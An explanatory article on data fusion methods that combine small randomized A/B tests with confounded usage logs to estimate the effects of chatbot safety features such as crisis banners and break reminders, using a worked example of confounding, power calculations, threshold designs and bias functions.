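# Combining Small Randomized Tests and Confounded Usage Logs to Estimate the Effects of AI Safety Measures

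## What a small trial and a large log can each show

In statistics, data fusion means estimating a treatment's effect from several data sets collected under different conditions, most often a randomized experiment and records from ordinary practice. Most of its methods come from medicine, where trial patients can be scarce and health records plentiful. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration relied on both kinds of evidence when it approved drugs for Fabry disease, a rare condition (Lin, Tarp and Evans, *Data fusion for efficiency gain in ATE estimation*, 2024).

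A company that adds a safety measure to an AI product has the same two kinds of evidence, but with a greater difference in size. It can run a trial, an A/B test in which chance decides which users receive the measure. It also has logs of ordinary use, in which something other than chance decided who received it. The trial is unbiased but small. The logs are enormous, but a comparison drawn from them can miss the true effect by an amount that nobody can determine from the logs alone. Data fusion methods have to address whether combining the two can establish a measure's effects on different groups of users, and how much the logs add to the trial.

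The measures at issue are ordinary product features. OpenAI's ChatGPT shows what the company calls "gentle reminders" to take a break during long sessions, and it displays local crisis resources to people who ask for instructions for self-harm. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that a model update cut the responses that fell short of the company's guidelines by 65% to 80%. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a 50% improvement in safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. Both figures measure the model's responses. Neither document reports whether users came to less harm. To find that out, researchers would have to compare people who had the measure with people who did not.

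### Potential outcomes, averages and the coin toss

Y(1) is the outcome for a user who receives the measure, and Y(0) is the outcome for the same user without it. The effect on that user is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). *Causal Inference* (2025) traces these "potential outcomes" to Jerzy Neyman, who introduced them for randomized experiments in 1923, and to Donald Rubin, who extended them in 1974 to data without randomization. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same user, which the statistician Paul Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) points out that analysts must therefore observe many units.

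Many users can reveal an average. The average effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over everyone in some population. The group effect is the same mean over users who share certain recorded traits x, such as heavy use of the product:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Here E stands for an average, and the bar restricts it to users whose recorded traits X equal x. τ(x) is the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE. Both definitions need two conditions that Lin and colleagues set out. The first is that the measure is a single, well-defined treatment, which fails if a company rewrites its prompt halfway through the logging period. The second is that one user's treatment doesn't affect other users' outcomes, which fails if users pass the prompt's advice on to friends.

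If a coin toss decides who sees a prompt, users who see it and users who don't are alike on average in every trait, recorded or not. The difference between their average outcomes then estimates the average effect, and the same comparison within a group estimates τ(x). A hidden confounder is an unrecorded trait that affects both whether a user receives the measure and the user's outcome. Random assignment prevents the trait from affecting who receives the measure, which is why *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) states that "randomization eliminates unmeasured confounding". Usage logs lack random assignment, so hidden confounders can bias estimates made from them.

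### A prompt that helps and looks harmful

Suppose a chatbot can show a prompt asking the user to pause and seek help, and the outcome is a harmful episode within the next 30 days. The company records whether each person is a heavy or light user but not whether they are in distress, which is the hidden confounder. In this invented example, 40% of heavy users and 10% of light users are in distress. A distressed user has a 20% chance of a harmful episode without the prompt and a 15% chance with it. For everyone else, the chance is 2% with or without the prompt.

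Averaging over distressed and other users gives the true effect for each group. Among heavy users, the harm rate is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 2% = 9.2% without the prompt and 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 2% = 7.2% with it, an effect of −2.0 percentage points. Among light users, the rates are 3.8% and 3.3%, an effect of −0.5 points. The prompt lowers the harm rate by the same amount for distressed users in both groups, so the effect is larger among heavy users only because more of them are distressed.

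The prompt is not randomly assigned in the logs. It is on for 60% of distressed users and 20% of the others, perhaps because people who feel bad look for the setting. Among 1,000 heavy users, 400 are in distress, and 240 of them have the prompt on, as do 120 of the other 600. Two thirds of the 360 users with the prompt are therefore in distress, compared with a quarter of the 640 without it. Distressed users have a harm rate of 15% with the prompt and 20% without it, while the rate for the others is 2% either way. The overall harm rate is therefore ⅔ × 15% + ⅓ × 2% = 10.67% with the prompt and ¼ × 20% + ¾ × 2% = 6.5% without it. The log contrast, written ω(x), is the difference in average outcome between treated and untreated users with the same recorded traits. For heavy users it is +4.17 points, which would wrongly suggest that the prompt causes harm if it were read as an effect.

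| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| In distress (unrecorded) | 40% | 10% |
| Harm rate if nobody had the prompt | 9.2% | 3.8% |
| Harm rate if everybody had it | 7.2% | 3.3% |
| **True effect, τ(x)** | **−2.0 points** | **−0.5 points** |
| In distress, among logged users with the prompt | 66.7% | 25% |
| In distress, among logged users without it | 25% | 5.3% |
| Harm rate, logged users with the prompt | 10.67% | 5.25% |
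| Harm rate, logged users without it | 6.50% | 2.95% |
| **Log contrast, ω(x)** | **+4.17 points** | **+2.30 points** |

The reversal occurs because the heavy users who have the prompt on were already at higher risk. If the prompt had stayed off for everyone, they would have suffered harm at a rate of 14%, because two thirds of them are in distress. The rate among heavy users without it is 6.5%, which is 7.5 points lower. The prompt reduces the treated users' rate by 3.33 points, more than the average effect of 2.0 because it reaches mostly people it can help. Their rate is still 4.17 points higher than that of the heavy users without the prompt.

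The log contrasts also rank the groups in the wrong order. The prompt helps heavy users four times as much as light users, but in the logs it appears to harm heavy users more. A company that used its logs to decide where to withdraw the prompt would therefore start with the users it helps most. Recording distress would have prevented these errors, because among distressed users in the logs the harm rate is 15% with the prompt and 20% without it, and that difference is the true effect.

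### More logs, same error

A common hope is that enough data will wash such errors out. To see why it does not, one needs the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the value on which it would settle with unlimited data of the same kind. For a difference between two rates p₁ and p₀, measured on n₁ and n₀ users, it is

√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ ]

With a million heavy users in the logs, 360,000 with the prompt and 640,000 without, the formula gives a standard error of 0.06 points. The usual 95% interval (1.96 standard errors each way) runs from +4.05 to +4.28, and the true effect, −2.0, lies about a hundred standard errors outside it. A log a hundred times larger would give an interval a tenth as wide around the same +4.17, with the true effect about a thousand standard errors away, because the formula accounts for sample size but not for distress. The distance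 in standard errors thus grows with the square root of the sample size. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) derives the same growth for polls of a close election, when people's willingness to answer is correlated with the candidate they prefer and the poll reaches a fixed share of voters.

The best-documented case comes from vaccination surveys, where the bias came from who answered rather than who received a treatment, though the arithmetic of a fixed bias is the same. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three US surveys with official counts of first COVID-19 doses. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week was 17 percentage points too high, and a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 per wave was 14 points too high. A panel of about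 1,000 people, recruited by post from a list of addresses, had intervals that contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey's estimate of the national rate in April was less accurate than a simple random sample of ten people would be expected to give. Its size did not ensure accurate comparisons between groups either. In March, its ranking of the states by uptake had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the official ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement, though this rose to 0.78 by May.

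The same conversion works for the chatbot. For heavy users, the log contrast has a typical error of roughly 6.2 points no matter how many users the log includes. A trial with 40 heavy users per arm (the group assigned to one of the two treatments) would have about the same error. For light users, the equivalent trial has 87 per arm. A trial of 80 people is too small to justify a decision about a safety measure, and the raw log contrast deserves no more trust.

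Pooling the two data sets does not help either. Adding 4,000 heavy users from a trial to the million in the logs moves the contrast only from +4.17 to +4.14. In *Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation*, Jung and Yang (2026) simulated trials of 300 to 3,000 people, each paired with 15,000 observational records. They scored each estimate of the average effect by its mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth. Simple pooling had 8.6 to 184 times the error of the trial alone. The ratio rose with the size of the trial, because the trial's own error shrank while the bias from confounding remained. These simulations had heavy confounding, however. When Jung and Yang reduced it to almost nothing, pooling did better than both the trial alone and their own more careful method. A company cannot tell from its logs alone whether the confounding in them is heavy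 or slight.

### What the trial leaves unresolved

Suppose the company runs a trial of 8,000 people, with 2,000 heavy users given the prompt and 2,000 not, and the same split for light users. The standard error is then 0.87 points for the heavy-user effect and 0.59 for the light-user effect. If both estimates equaled the true effects, the 95% interval for heavy users would run from −3.7 to −0.3, which excludes zero. The interval for light users would run from −1.6 to +0.6, which includes a benefit three times the real one, no effect, and some harm.

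Estimates seldom land exactly on the truth, so people who plan trials ask about power: the probability that the trial's interval will exclude zero, given a real effect of a certain size. Planners conventionally aim for 80%. This trial has a power of about 64% for the heavy-user effect and about 14% for the light-user effect. The number of users that each arm needs for 80% power is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀) ] / τ²

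where 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and 0.84 is the point on the standard normal curve with 80% of the probability below it. For heavy users the formula gives about 2,950 per arm, not far above what the company has. For light users it gives about 21,500. The square in the denominator is to blame, since halving an effect quadruples the sample needed to detect it.

Showing that the prompt does more for one group than for another is even harder. The difference between two estimates carries the errors of both, so its standard error is √(0.87² + 0.59²) = 1.05 points, against a true difference of 1.5. The average effect over all 8,000 participants has a standard error half as large, 0.52 points. Because the standard error falls only with the square root of the sample, a difference between two equally large groups takes about four times as many users to establish as an average effect of the same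 size. *Methods for Integrating Trials and Non-Experimental Data to Examine Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (Brantner, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) cites this factor of four as a rule of thumb and describes randomized trials as typically underpowered for detecting such differences. The factor is larger when the groups differ by less than the average effect, and reaches sixteen if they differ by half as much. Splitting the 4,000 heavy users evenly across ten regions raises the standard error within each region to about 2.7 points, more than the whole effect.

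Real harm rates are also likely to be much lower than 4% or 9%. OpenAI estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. Only some of these people will come to harm. If a prompt lowered the rate of some such harm by a fifth, from 0.10% to 0.08%, a trial would need about 350,000 users per arm to detect the change with 80% power.

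Even that requirement assumes perfect measurement. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the rare conversations it is trying to detect. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand unaffected users, the recorded rate would roughly double in both arms, and the requirement would rise to about 745,000 users per arm.

Such trials are conceivable for the largest products. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, so two arms of 350,000 would include fewer than one in a thousand of them. Few companies have nearly that many users. A trial of this size would also leave hundreds of thousands of people without a measure that the company presumably believes is protective.

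### What the logs might add

A log of a million users shows very precisely how harm varies with age, region or hours of use, and much of that pattern may be sound even where the comparison between treated and untreated users is wrong. Combining the log with a trial can give a more precise estimate than the trial alone if a modest trial is enough to correct the bias from confounding, or if the log is used only to reduce noise in the trial's own estimate. *Causal inference methods for combining randomized trials and observational studies* (Colnet, Mayer and colleagues, 2020) singles out effects that differ between groups as a case where the extra precision would be useful, because trials are so often too small to estimate them well.

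For the average effect, adding the logs helps more when the trial is small. With 300 participants, Jung and Yang's noise-stripping method reduced the mean squared error to between 45% and 60% of the trial's own. With 3,000, the figure was 77% to 100%, so in some of the simulations the logs added nothing. For group effects, it stayed between 53% and 67% at every trial size. Halving the mean squared error is roughly equivalent to doubling the size of the trial. A gain of that size would cut the light-user requirement from 21,500 per arm to about 11,000, which is still more than five times the size of the trial the company ran.

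The logs also include people the trial never reached, such as teenagers if the company enrolled only adults, or speakers of languages in which it ran no test. Colnet and colleagues note that trial samples can differ markedly from the population that will receive a treatment, and that large observational samples often represent it better. Estimating effects for people outside the trial may be the most attractive use of the logs, but it is also the most open to error. If the trial enrolled no teenagers, there is no randomized comparison to check their log data against, so an estimate for them depends on whether a correction learned from adults still holds.

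## How users come to receive the measure, and when the logs hide a confounder

The bias in a log contrast depends on how users came to receive the measure. In the running example, users chose whether to turn the prompt on, and those in distress did so more often. For other measures, a classifier, a release schedule or an employee's judgment determines who receives them. Some of these ways of assigning a measure leave no hidden confounder, provided the company stored the information behind each decision.

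### Users, release schedules and reviewers

When users opt in to a measure, the logs rarely record why. The measure can look harmful if people turn it on because they are distressed, and it will look more protective than it is if it appeals mainly to cautious people who were never at much risk. People may also turn it off in response to how they are doing, which adds another error. An analyst can avoid this last error by grouping users by their setting at the start of the period, but their reasons for choosing that setting remain unrecorded.

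When a developer rolls out a measure by region, date or app version, most users don't choose whether they get it. Comparisons can still mislead, because people who install an update on its first day differ from people who put it off for months. If the measure goes live everywhere on one date, a before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of anything else that changed around then, such as the underlying model. If it goes live country by country, country is not a hidden confounder, because the logs record it. But after the launch a country has no untreated users, so it lacks overlap, the condition that every kind of user studied had some chance of each treatment. The analyst has to compare it with another country or an earlier month, and assume that outcomes there show what would have happened without the measure. Randomizing the order of the countries would turn the rollout into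 a trial, but with only as many independent units as there are countries.

Confounding is likely to be worst under staff review, because reviewers look for the people at highest risk and may know things that the logs don't record. Anthropic, for example, has procedures for safety concerns that come from user reports and third-party referrals rather than from its automated detection.

Real measures often combine several routes. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature in which an adult user names a trusted person, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects a possible risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person, and a small team of trained reviewers decides whether to do so. Users whose contacts are notified have enrolled, found someone willing, and written something that triggered the detection and led reviewers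 to send a notification. Comparing them with everyone else would mix the notification's effect with the effects of these differences. Restricting the comparison to enrolled users whose conversations reached the reviewers would leave the reviewers' judgment as the main confounder.

### When a classifier triggers the measure

Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes a measure much like the prompt in the running example. A classifier scans conversations on Claude.ai, and when it detects a possible risk of suicide or self-harm, a banner appears with links to human support. Suppose such a classifier gives each conversation a score between 0 and 1, and the banner appears whenever the score is at least 0.8. Distressed users will tend to score higher, but if the company logs the score and the rule, it has recorded everything that determines who sees the banner. Two users with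 the same score get the same treatment however distressed they are, so there is no hidden confounder.

The same fact rules out the obvious comparison. Above 0.8 there are no untreated users, and below it there are no treated ones. What remains is a comparison between users just above the threshold and users just below it, known as a regression discontinuity. If S is the score and t the threshold, the effect at the threshold is

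τ(t) = lim E[Y | S = s] as s falls to t − lim E[Y | S = s] as s rises to t

This requires that average outcomes, with the banner and without it, would each change smoothly with the score around t. Any jump at t is then due to the banner. In practice, analysts fit a line on each side of t and give more weight to users close to it. A wider band around t includes more users, but they are less alike.

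*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) applied this method to a working safety classifier. Facebook scores comments for violence and incitement, hides those above one threshold and deletes those above a higher one. A trial would have meant leaving harmful comments up, and malicious users could have exploited it. User reports can bring down a comment that scored too low for deletion, and other systems can exempt one that scored high enough, so the researchers divided the jump in later behavior at the threshold by the jump in the probability of deletion. Among people with no recent violations, deletion reduced the number of comments that Facebook hid or deleted in the next week by 0.12 per person, compared with an average of 0.23 for people just below the threshold. It also reduced the number of comments they posted that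 week by 4.6, from an average of 13. The drop in posting faded within a month, but the drop in rule-breaking did not. Hiding comments had no detectable effect.

The study began with 412 million comments, but the one-week estimate comes from about 162,000 people who had posted a comment scoring within five percentage points of the deletion threshold. The estimate applies only at that threshold, and it compares deletion with hiding, because Facebook already hides comments that score slightly too low for deletion. A chatbot company's estimate would also apply only at its threshold, so a comparison at 0.8 gives no evidence about users who score 0.99, who may be the users the banner is mainly for.

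A threshold comparison also misses any effect that the rule has on everybody. Imai, Nishida and Okamoto (2026), in *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs*, reanalyzed an experiment in Malawi that offered some students a cash award for finishing in the top 15% on an exam. Receiving the award appeared to improve scores the following year. But the offer lowered them by more than twice as much, perhaps because the target discouraged students, so the program's overall effect was negative. Similarly, users who learn that certain words trigger a banner or a message to a relative might stop confiding in the chatbot, whichever side of the threshold they are on. A company could measure the rule's overall effect, including this one, by randomly assigning users to different thresholds, or to none, and comparing everyone in each arm. Imai and colleagues need a further assumption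 only to separate the effect of the rule from the effect of receiving the measure, roughly that changing the threshold doesn't change how users rank by score.

### Data that the company holds but leaves out

Logging the score removes the confounder only if the analyst uses the score. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about recommender systems, the field in which the advertising company Criteo works. Ordinary engineering introduces hidden confounding into these systems, even though the company has all the data that determines a recommender's choices, which should make such confounding impossible.

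In one example, a team chooses recommendations using a user feature x₁ on the first day, and both x₁ and x₂ on the second. The team then decides that x₂ is not worth the engineering cost and retrains its model on the second day's log with x₁ alone. In that log, x₂ influenced both the recommendation and the chance of a click, so leaving it out turns it into a confounder, and the retrained model picks worse recommendations. In a simulation with 400,000 records, the damage lasted one day, because the next log came from a system that used only x₁.

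An A/B test can prolong the problem. If version A uses only x₁, version B uses both features, and both train on a common log, then A performs worse for as long as the test runs. Training each version on its own log fixes this but leaves each with less data. Modular systems have a similar weakness. One team may model clicks and another sales, each with its own features, although the recommendation depends on both models. Any feature that only one team uses can then confound the other team's estimates. Merkov and colleagues recommend fitting a single model with all the features that influenced the decision, then simplifying the rule for deployment.

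The same mistake could happen with a safety measure. The classifier scores whole conversations, but the team evaluating the banner works from a table of ages, regions and hours of use. Unless that table includes the classifier's score, distress confounds the comparison just as it would if nobody had measured it.

### A little randomness near the threshold

A company that controls the rule can use a tie-breaker design, which randomizes who gets the banner near the threshold. For example, the banner might always appear for scores above 0.9, never for scores below 0.7, and by coin toss in between, so the people with the clearest need still get it. Kluger and Owen (2021), in *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs*, prove that, in large samples, a pure threshold rule needs about 2.8 times as many people as a tie-breaker design to estimate the effect at a single score equally well.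 The tie-breaker design also lets the company estimate the effect at every score between 0.7 and 0.9.

Widening the band helps further. Kluger and Owen cite a formula by Owen and Varian for the case in which scores are evenly spread, the threshold is in the middle and outcomes follow a straight line on each side. If a share Δ of users is in the randomized band, the variance of the estimated effect is proportional to

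1 / [1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²)]

Randomizing half the users divides the variance by 2.3, and randomizing all of them divides it by 4. If users with higher scores benefit more, the benefit lost by randomizing grows with Δ², so randomizing half the users loses a quarter as much benefit as randomizing everyone.

The payments company Stripe has used a one-sided version of this idea. Its fraud model blocks payments that score above 50, so nobody can find out whether the blocked payments were fraudulent. Manapat explains in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* that Stripe therefore lets some of them through at random, often when the score is just above 50 and very seldom when it is near 100. For each payment, Stripe logs the score, the probability of letting it through, the original decision and the final one. It then weights each payment that goes through by one divided by that probability.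 In Manapat's simplest example, 5% of 100,000 high-scoring payments go through, and 4,000 of these 5,000 prove fraudulent. Each represents 20 payments, which gives an estimate of 80,000 frauds. Letting more payments through narrows the margin of error but costs more money. Withholding a crisis banner at random would put people at risk who may already be in danger, which is a reason to keep the band narrow and away from the highest scores.

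### Recording the probability of each action

Weighting by one over the probability works wherever software assigns a treatment at random with a probability that it records. Let Tᵢ be 1 if user i had the measure and 0 otherwise, and let eᵢ be the recorded probability of receiving it. The estimated average outcome if everybody had the measure is

Σ (TᵢYᵢ / eᵢ) ÷ Σ (Tᵢ / eᵢ)

Suppose that, in the running example, software had turned the prompt on with a probability of 60% when a conversation suggested distress and 20% when it did not, and had stored the probability but not the reason. Among 1,000 heavy users, the 240 distressed users with the prompt count as 240/0.6 = 400 people, and the 120 others with it count as 120/0.2 = 600. Their weighted harm rate is 7.2%, which is the true rate if everyone had the prompt. For users without the prompt, the weights are 1/0.4 and 1/0.8, and the weighted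 harm rate is 9.2%. The difference is the true effect of −2.0 percentage points, which the analyst can calculate from the stored probabilities without knowing who was in distress.

The probability has to be the one the software used. An analyst who estimates it afterwards from usage data will find that 36% of heavy users had the prompt, give them all the same weight, and get +4.17 again. Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, prove that the usual checks do not catch this error. One such check is whether the weights average 1 across all users. Here the wrong weights pass, because 360 weights of 1/0.36 add up to 1,000. In a simulation with two million records, estimates based on probabilities obtained this way ranked the worse of two recommendations higher unless the original system had chosen almost at random.

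*Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) checked estimates from properly logged probabilities against randomized tests at Netflix. The Netflix homepage consists of rows of titles, and part of the recommender makes its choices with some randomness and logs the probabilities. For each row, the researchers compared weighted engagement between sessions that included the row and sessions that did not. Because very small probabilities produce enormous weights, they raised any probability below 0.0001 to that value. They also capped probabilities at 0.9999 and required at least 100 observations per row. Their benchmark was 11 A/B tests in which Netflix removed series of rows and measured the lost engagement. The log estimates accounted for 82% of the variation between the tests' results (R² = 0.82).

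This is good evidence that the method can work in a live product, but eleven tests is a small sample. If each counts as one independent point, the 95% interval for R² runs from about 0.45 to 0.95. An R² from a fitted line would be just as high if every log estimate were twice the true effect. The researchers tried several formulas before choosing one, and if they chose it using these same tests, the R² is somewhat inflated. The comparison also concerns average engagement, which occurs often and can be measured quickly. A hundred observations may be enough to estimate how often people watch something, but they would usually include no cases of a harm that affects one user in a thousand.

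### Inviting users at random

With an opt-in measure the company has no probability to log, because the user decides. It can still randomize an invitation to switch the measure on. The invitation is then what economists call an instrument: something that changes who receives a treatment and affects the outcome in no other way. The effect on people who respond to it is the same kind of ratio that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used at Facebook's threshold:

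(harm rate if invited − harm rate if not) ÷ (uptake if invited − uptake if not)

Suppose an invitation raises uptake from 60% to 90% among distressed heavy users and from 20% to 30% among other heavy users. Overall uptake rises from 36% to 54%, and the harm rate falls from 8.0% to 7.4%. Dividing the change in the harm rate (−0.6 points) by the change in uptake (0.18) gives an effect of −3.3 points. This is correct for the people who respond to the invitation, two thirds of whom are in distress, but it overstates the average effect on all heavy users, which is −2.0 points.

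The calculation fails if the invitation mentions a helpline, because the invitation could then help people who never turn the prompt on. It also requires that nobody turns the prompt off because of the invitation. It needs many more users than a direct trial, because most people behave the same way whether or not they are invited. Detecting a fall of 0.6 points with 80% power takes about 31,000 heavy users per arm, compared with 2,950 if the company could assign the prompt directly.

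### Replies that the chatbot could have sent

Some measures are part of what the chatbot writes. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same message could have received a different reply. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, propose also recording, for each interaction, at least one reply that the system could have shown but did not, and how probable that reply was relative to the one it showed. They call such records logged counterfactual exposures.

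Suppose the company wants to know whether replies that encourage people to seek help reduce harm. Let V be 1 if the reply shown does so and 0 if it does not, and let V′ be the same for the reply not shown. In the simplest case the system drafts two replies and a coin toss decides which to send. The effect is then

E[Y | V = 1, V′ = 0] − E[Y | V = 0, V′ = 1]

Everyone in this comparison had one draft of each kind. Distressed users may be much more likely to get such a mixed pair, but the coin flip divides them evenly between the two groups. A hidden trait can affect which replies the system drafts but not which one it sends, so it does not bias the result. If the two drafts had unequal chances of being sent, weights based on the recorded probabilities correct for that.

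The analyst has to drop pairs in which both drafts encourage help or neither does, because they contain no comparison. If these pairs made up half the data, keeping them in the average would halve the estimate. The analyst can also use the unsent draft to check simpler analyses. That draft cannot have affected the user, so if it still predicts harm after the analyst accounts for the reply sent, the system is tailoring its drafts to something that also affects harm.

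Few systems log these probabilities. A company that has saved the conversation can estimate them by running the model on it repeatedly and counting how often the replies encourage help, as long as it uses the same model version, instructions and randomness setting. Athey and colleagues suggest checking these estimates against the original replies. Among conversations where 30% of the reruns encourage help, about 30% of the original replies should have done so too.

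Proofs and a linear model support the method, which measures the effect of helpful replies as this particular chatbot writes them. If those replies are also longer or warmer, the estimate includes the effects of length and warmth. It also excludes users who were certain to get the kind of reply they got, so if the model always urges users who mention suicide to seek help, those conversations contribute nothing. A banner triggered by a fixed rule has no randomness for the method to use.

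Comparisons of effects between groups can mislead when the feature varies in degree, such as how strongly a reply urges the user to seek help. The model may draft more forceful pairs for heavy users, and if forceful replies work differently from mild ones, heavy users will seem to respond differently even when they do not. Athey and colleagues recommend comparing groups using pairs with the same average strength. A single reply is unlikely to change whether someone comes to harm over the next 30 days, so the approach is better suited to outcomes soon after the reply, such as whether the user opens a helpline link.

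## The bias function and the assumptions that identify it

If nothing in the logs was random, or nobody stored the probabilities, a company has to learn from its trial how far the log contrast is from the true effect. That distance is the bias function:

b(x) = ω(x) − τ(x)

For heavy users in the running example, the log contrast is +4.17 percentage points and the effect is −2.0, so b is +6.17. For light users, the log contrast is +2.30 and the effect is −0.50, so b is +2.80. A company that knew b could subtract it from the log contrast and get the effect for each group with the precision of a million-user log.

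### One bias for each treatment

The log contrast is a difference between two averages, and confounding distorts both. Dimitriou, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Data Fusion*, define a separate bias for each treatment a, where a is 1 with the measure and 0 without it:

d(x, a) = E[Y | X = x, T = a, logs] − E[Y(a) | X = x, logs]

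The first term is the average outcome of the logged users who had treatment a. The second is the average if every logged user with traits x had it. Taking the difference between the two treatments gives

b(x) = d(x, 1) − d(x, 0)

Heavy users with the prompt have a harm rate of 10.67%, but the rate would be 7.2% if all heavy users had it, so d(x, 1) is +3.47 points. Heavy users without the prompt have a rate of 6.5%, but the rate would be 9.2% if none had it, so d(x, 0) is −2.70 points. Both differences arise because the share of users in distress differs between the groups. Two thirds of treated users are in distress, compared with 40% of all heavy users. Distress adds 13 points of risk with the prompt, and 13 times the excess share of 26.7% is 3.47 points. Among untreated users, the share in distress is 15 points too low, and distress adds 18 points of risk without the prompt, which gives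 −2.70 points. The treated group's harm rate is therefore too high and the untreated group's too low, so the two errors add up when the groups are compared.

*B-CALM* (Asiaee and Pal, 2026) also splits the bias into a baseline bias, the error for untreated users (−2.70 here), and a comparative bias, the error in the contrast (+6.17). The baseline bias matters when analysts use logged untreated users as extra controls. Colnet and colleagues note that medical researchers do this to make trials cheaper and to ease ethical objections to control groups. If the company gave the prompt to everyone in its trial and used logged heavy users as the only controls, it would compare 7.2% with 6.5% and conclude that the prompt does harm.

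### What the trial has to supply

The logs alone cannot reveal b, because each d(x, a) includes potential outcomes that nobody observed. The trial fills this gap through two equalities:

E[Y | X = x, T = a, trial] = E[Y(a) | X = x, trial] = E[Y(a) | X = x, logs]

The equality on the left requires a valid trial, in which the company assigned the measure at random and recorded everyone's outcomes, and participants stuck to their assigned treatment. The equality on the right is the transport assumption that, for users with the same recorded traits, each treatment leads to the same average outcome in both populations. The analyst can then replace the unobservable term in d(x, a) with an average from the trial.

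Overlap means that both the trial and the logs include treated and untreated users with traits x, which ensures that these averages exist. If the trial enrolled no teenagers, it gives no value of b for them. If a fixed score triggers a banner, overlap fails in the logs because users with the same score are either all treated or all untreated, so there is no log contrast to correct.

Colnet and colleagues list several versions of the transport assumption. Under the strictest, being in the trial is unrelated to both potential outcomes among users with the same recorded traits. A weaker version requires only that such users have the same average outcomes in and out of the trial, and the weakest requires only the same average effects. The weakest is enough to identify b. Suppose the heavy users in the trial had a harm rate one point lower than other heavy users, with or without the prompt. Both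 treatment-specific biases would then be off by a point, but b would still be +6.17.

Whether effects transport also depends on whether the analyst measures them as proportional changes or in percentage points. If trial participants had half the risk of other heavy users, and the prompt reduced everyone's risk by the same proportion, the effect in the trial would be −1.0 percentage points instead of −2.0. Only the proportional effect would carry over to the logs.

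A hidden trait can bias transport if it changes the effect and is more common in one population than in the other. Under a linear model, *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) shows that the resulting error is the product of how strongly the trait changes the effect and how much its prevalence differs between the populations. For example, people in distress might be less willing to join a trial. If only 30% of the trial's heavy users were in distress, instead of 40%, the error would be −5 × (−0.10) = +0.5 points even with perfect randomization, and the trial would find an effect of −1.5.

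### Other definitions of the bias

Some papers define the bias with the opposite sign. *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding* (Kallus, Puli and Shalit, 2018) uses η(x) = τ(x) − ω(x), which is −6.17 for heavy users and is added to the log contrast as a correction rather than subtracted as an error. Whether a positive b makes the treatment look better or worse than it is depends on the outcome. In an example by Kallus and colleagues, "dutiful" patients look after their health and are also more likely to seek treatment. The outcome is a measure of health, so a positive b makes the treatment look better. When the outcome is harm, as with the prompt, a positive b makes the treatment look worse.

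Yang, Zeng and Wang (2020), in *Improved Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Leveraging Trial and Observational Studies*, start from a different comparison. Their confounding function is the difference in untreated outcomes between the users who received the treatment and those who did not:

λ(x) = E[Y(0) | X = x, T = 1, logs] − E[Y(0) | X = x, T = 0, logs]

For heavy users, λ is the 7.5-point difference in underlying risk that made the prompt look harmful. Adding the effect on treated users, −3.33 points, gives the log contrast of +4.17 points. To get from the log contrast to τ(x), Yang and colleagues assume that the effect on treated logged users equals the effect in the trial. This assumption fails in the example because the prompt helps only distressed users, who are also the most likely to turn it on. If the prompt instead lowered everyone's risk by two points, λ and b would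 both be 7.5.

| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| Bias for treated users, d(x, 1) | +3.47 | +1.95 |
| Bias for untreated users, d(x, 0) | −2.70 | −0.85 |
| **Bias function, b(x)** | **+6.17** | **+2.80** |
| Effect on all users, τ(x) | −2.00 | −0.50 |
| Effect on treated logged users | −3.33 | −1.25 |
| Confounding function of Yang and colleagues, λ(x) | +7.50 | +3.55 |

The distinction doesn't matter if the analyst simply subtracts the trial's effect from the log contrast, as Yang and colleagues' formula does. The result, 6.17, is b under another name. The distinction matters when the analyst uses outside knowledge. For example, old records might show that the people who later turned the prompt on already had a harm rate 7.5 points higher than the rest. That is evidence about λ, and subtracting it from +4.17 gives −3.33, the effect on people who chose the prompt. A company deciding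 whether to withdraw an optional prompt may well want that number, but one deciding whether to turn the prompt on for everyone needs the effect on the heavy users who don't yet have it, which is only −1.25.

### A function that absorbs every difference

*Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect with Right-censored Data* (Mao, Yang and Wang, 2025) defines an omnibus bias function that covers confounding, measurement error, differences in outcomes between the two sources, and censoring, which occurs when researchers lose track of people before the study ends. The approach is attractive because its identifying assumptions apply only to the trial. Suppose the chatbot's logs captured only half of all harmful episodes. The log contrast for heavy users would fall to +2.08 and the omnibus bias to +4.08, and subtracting the bias from the contrast would still give −2.0.

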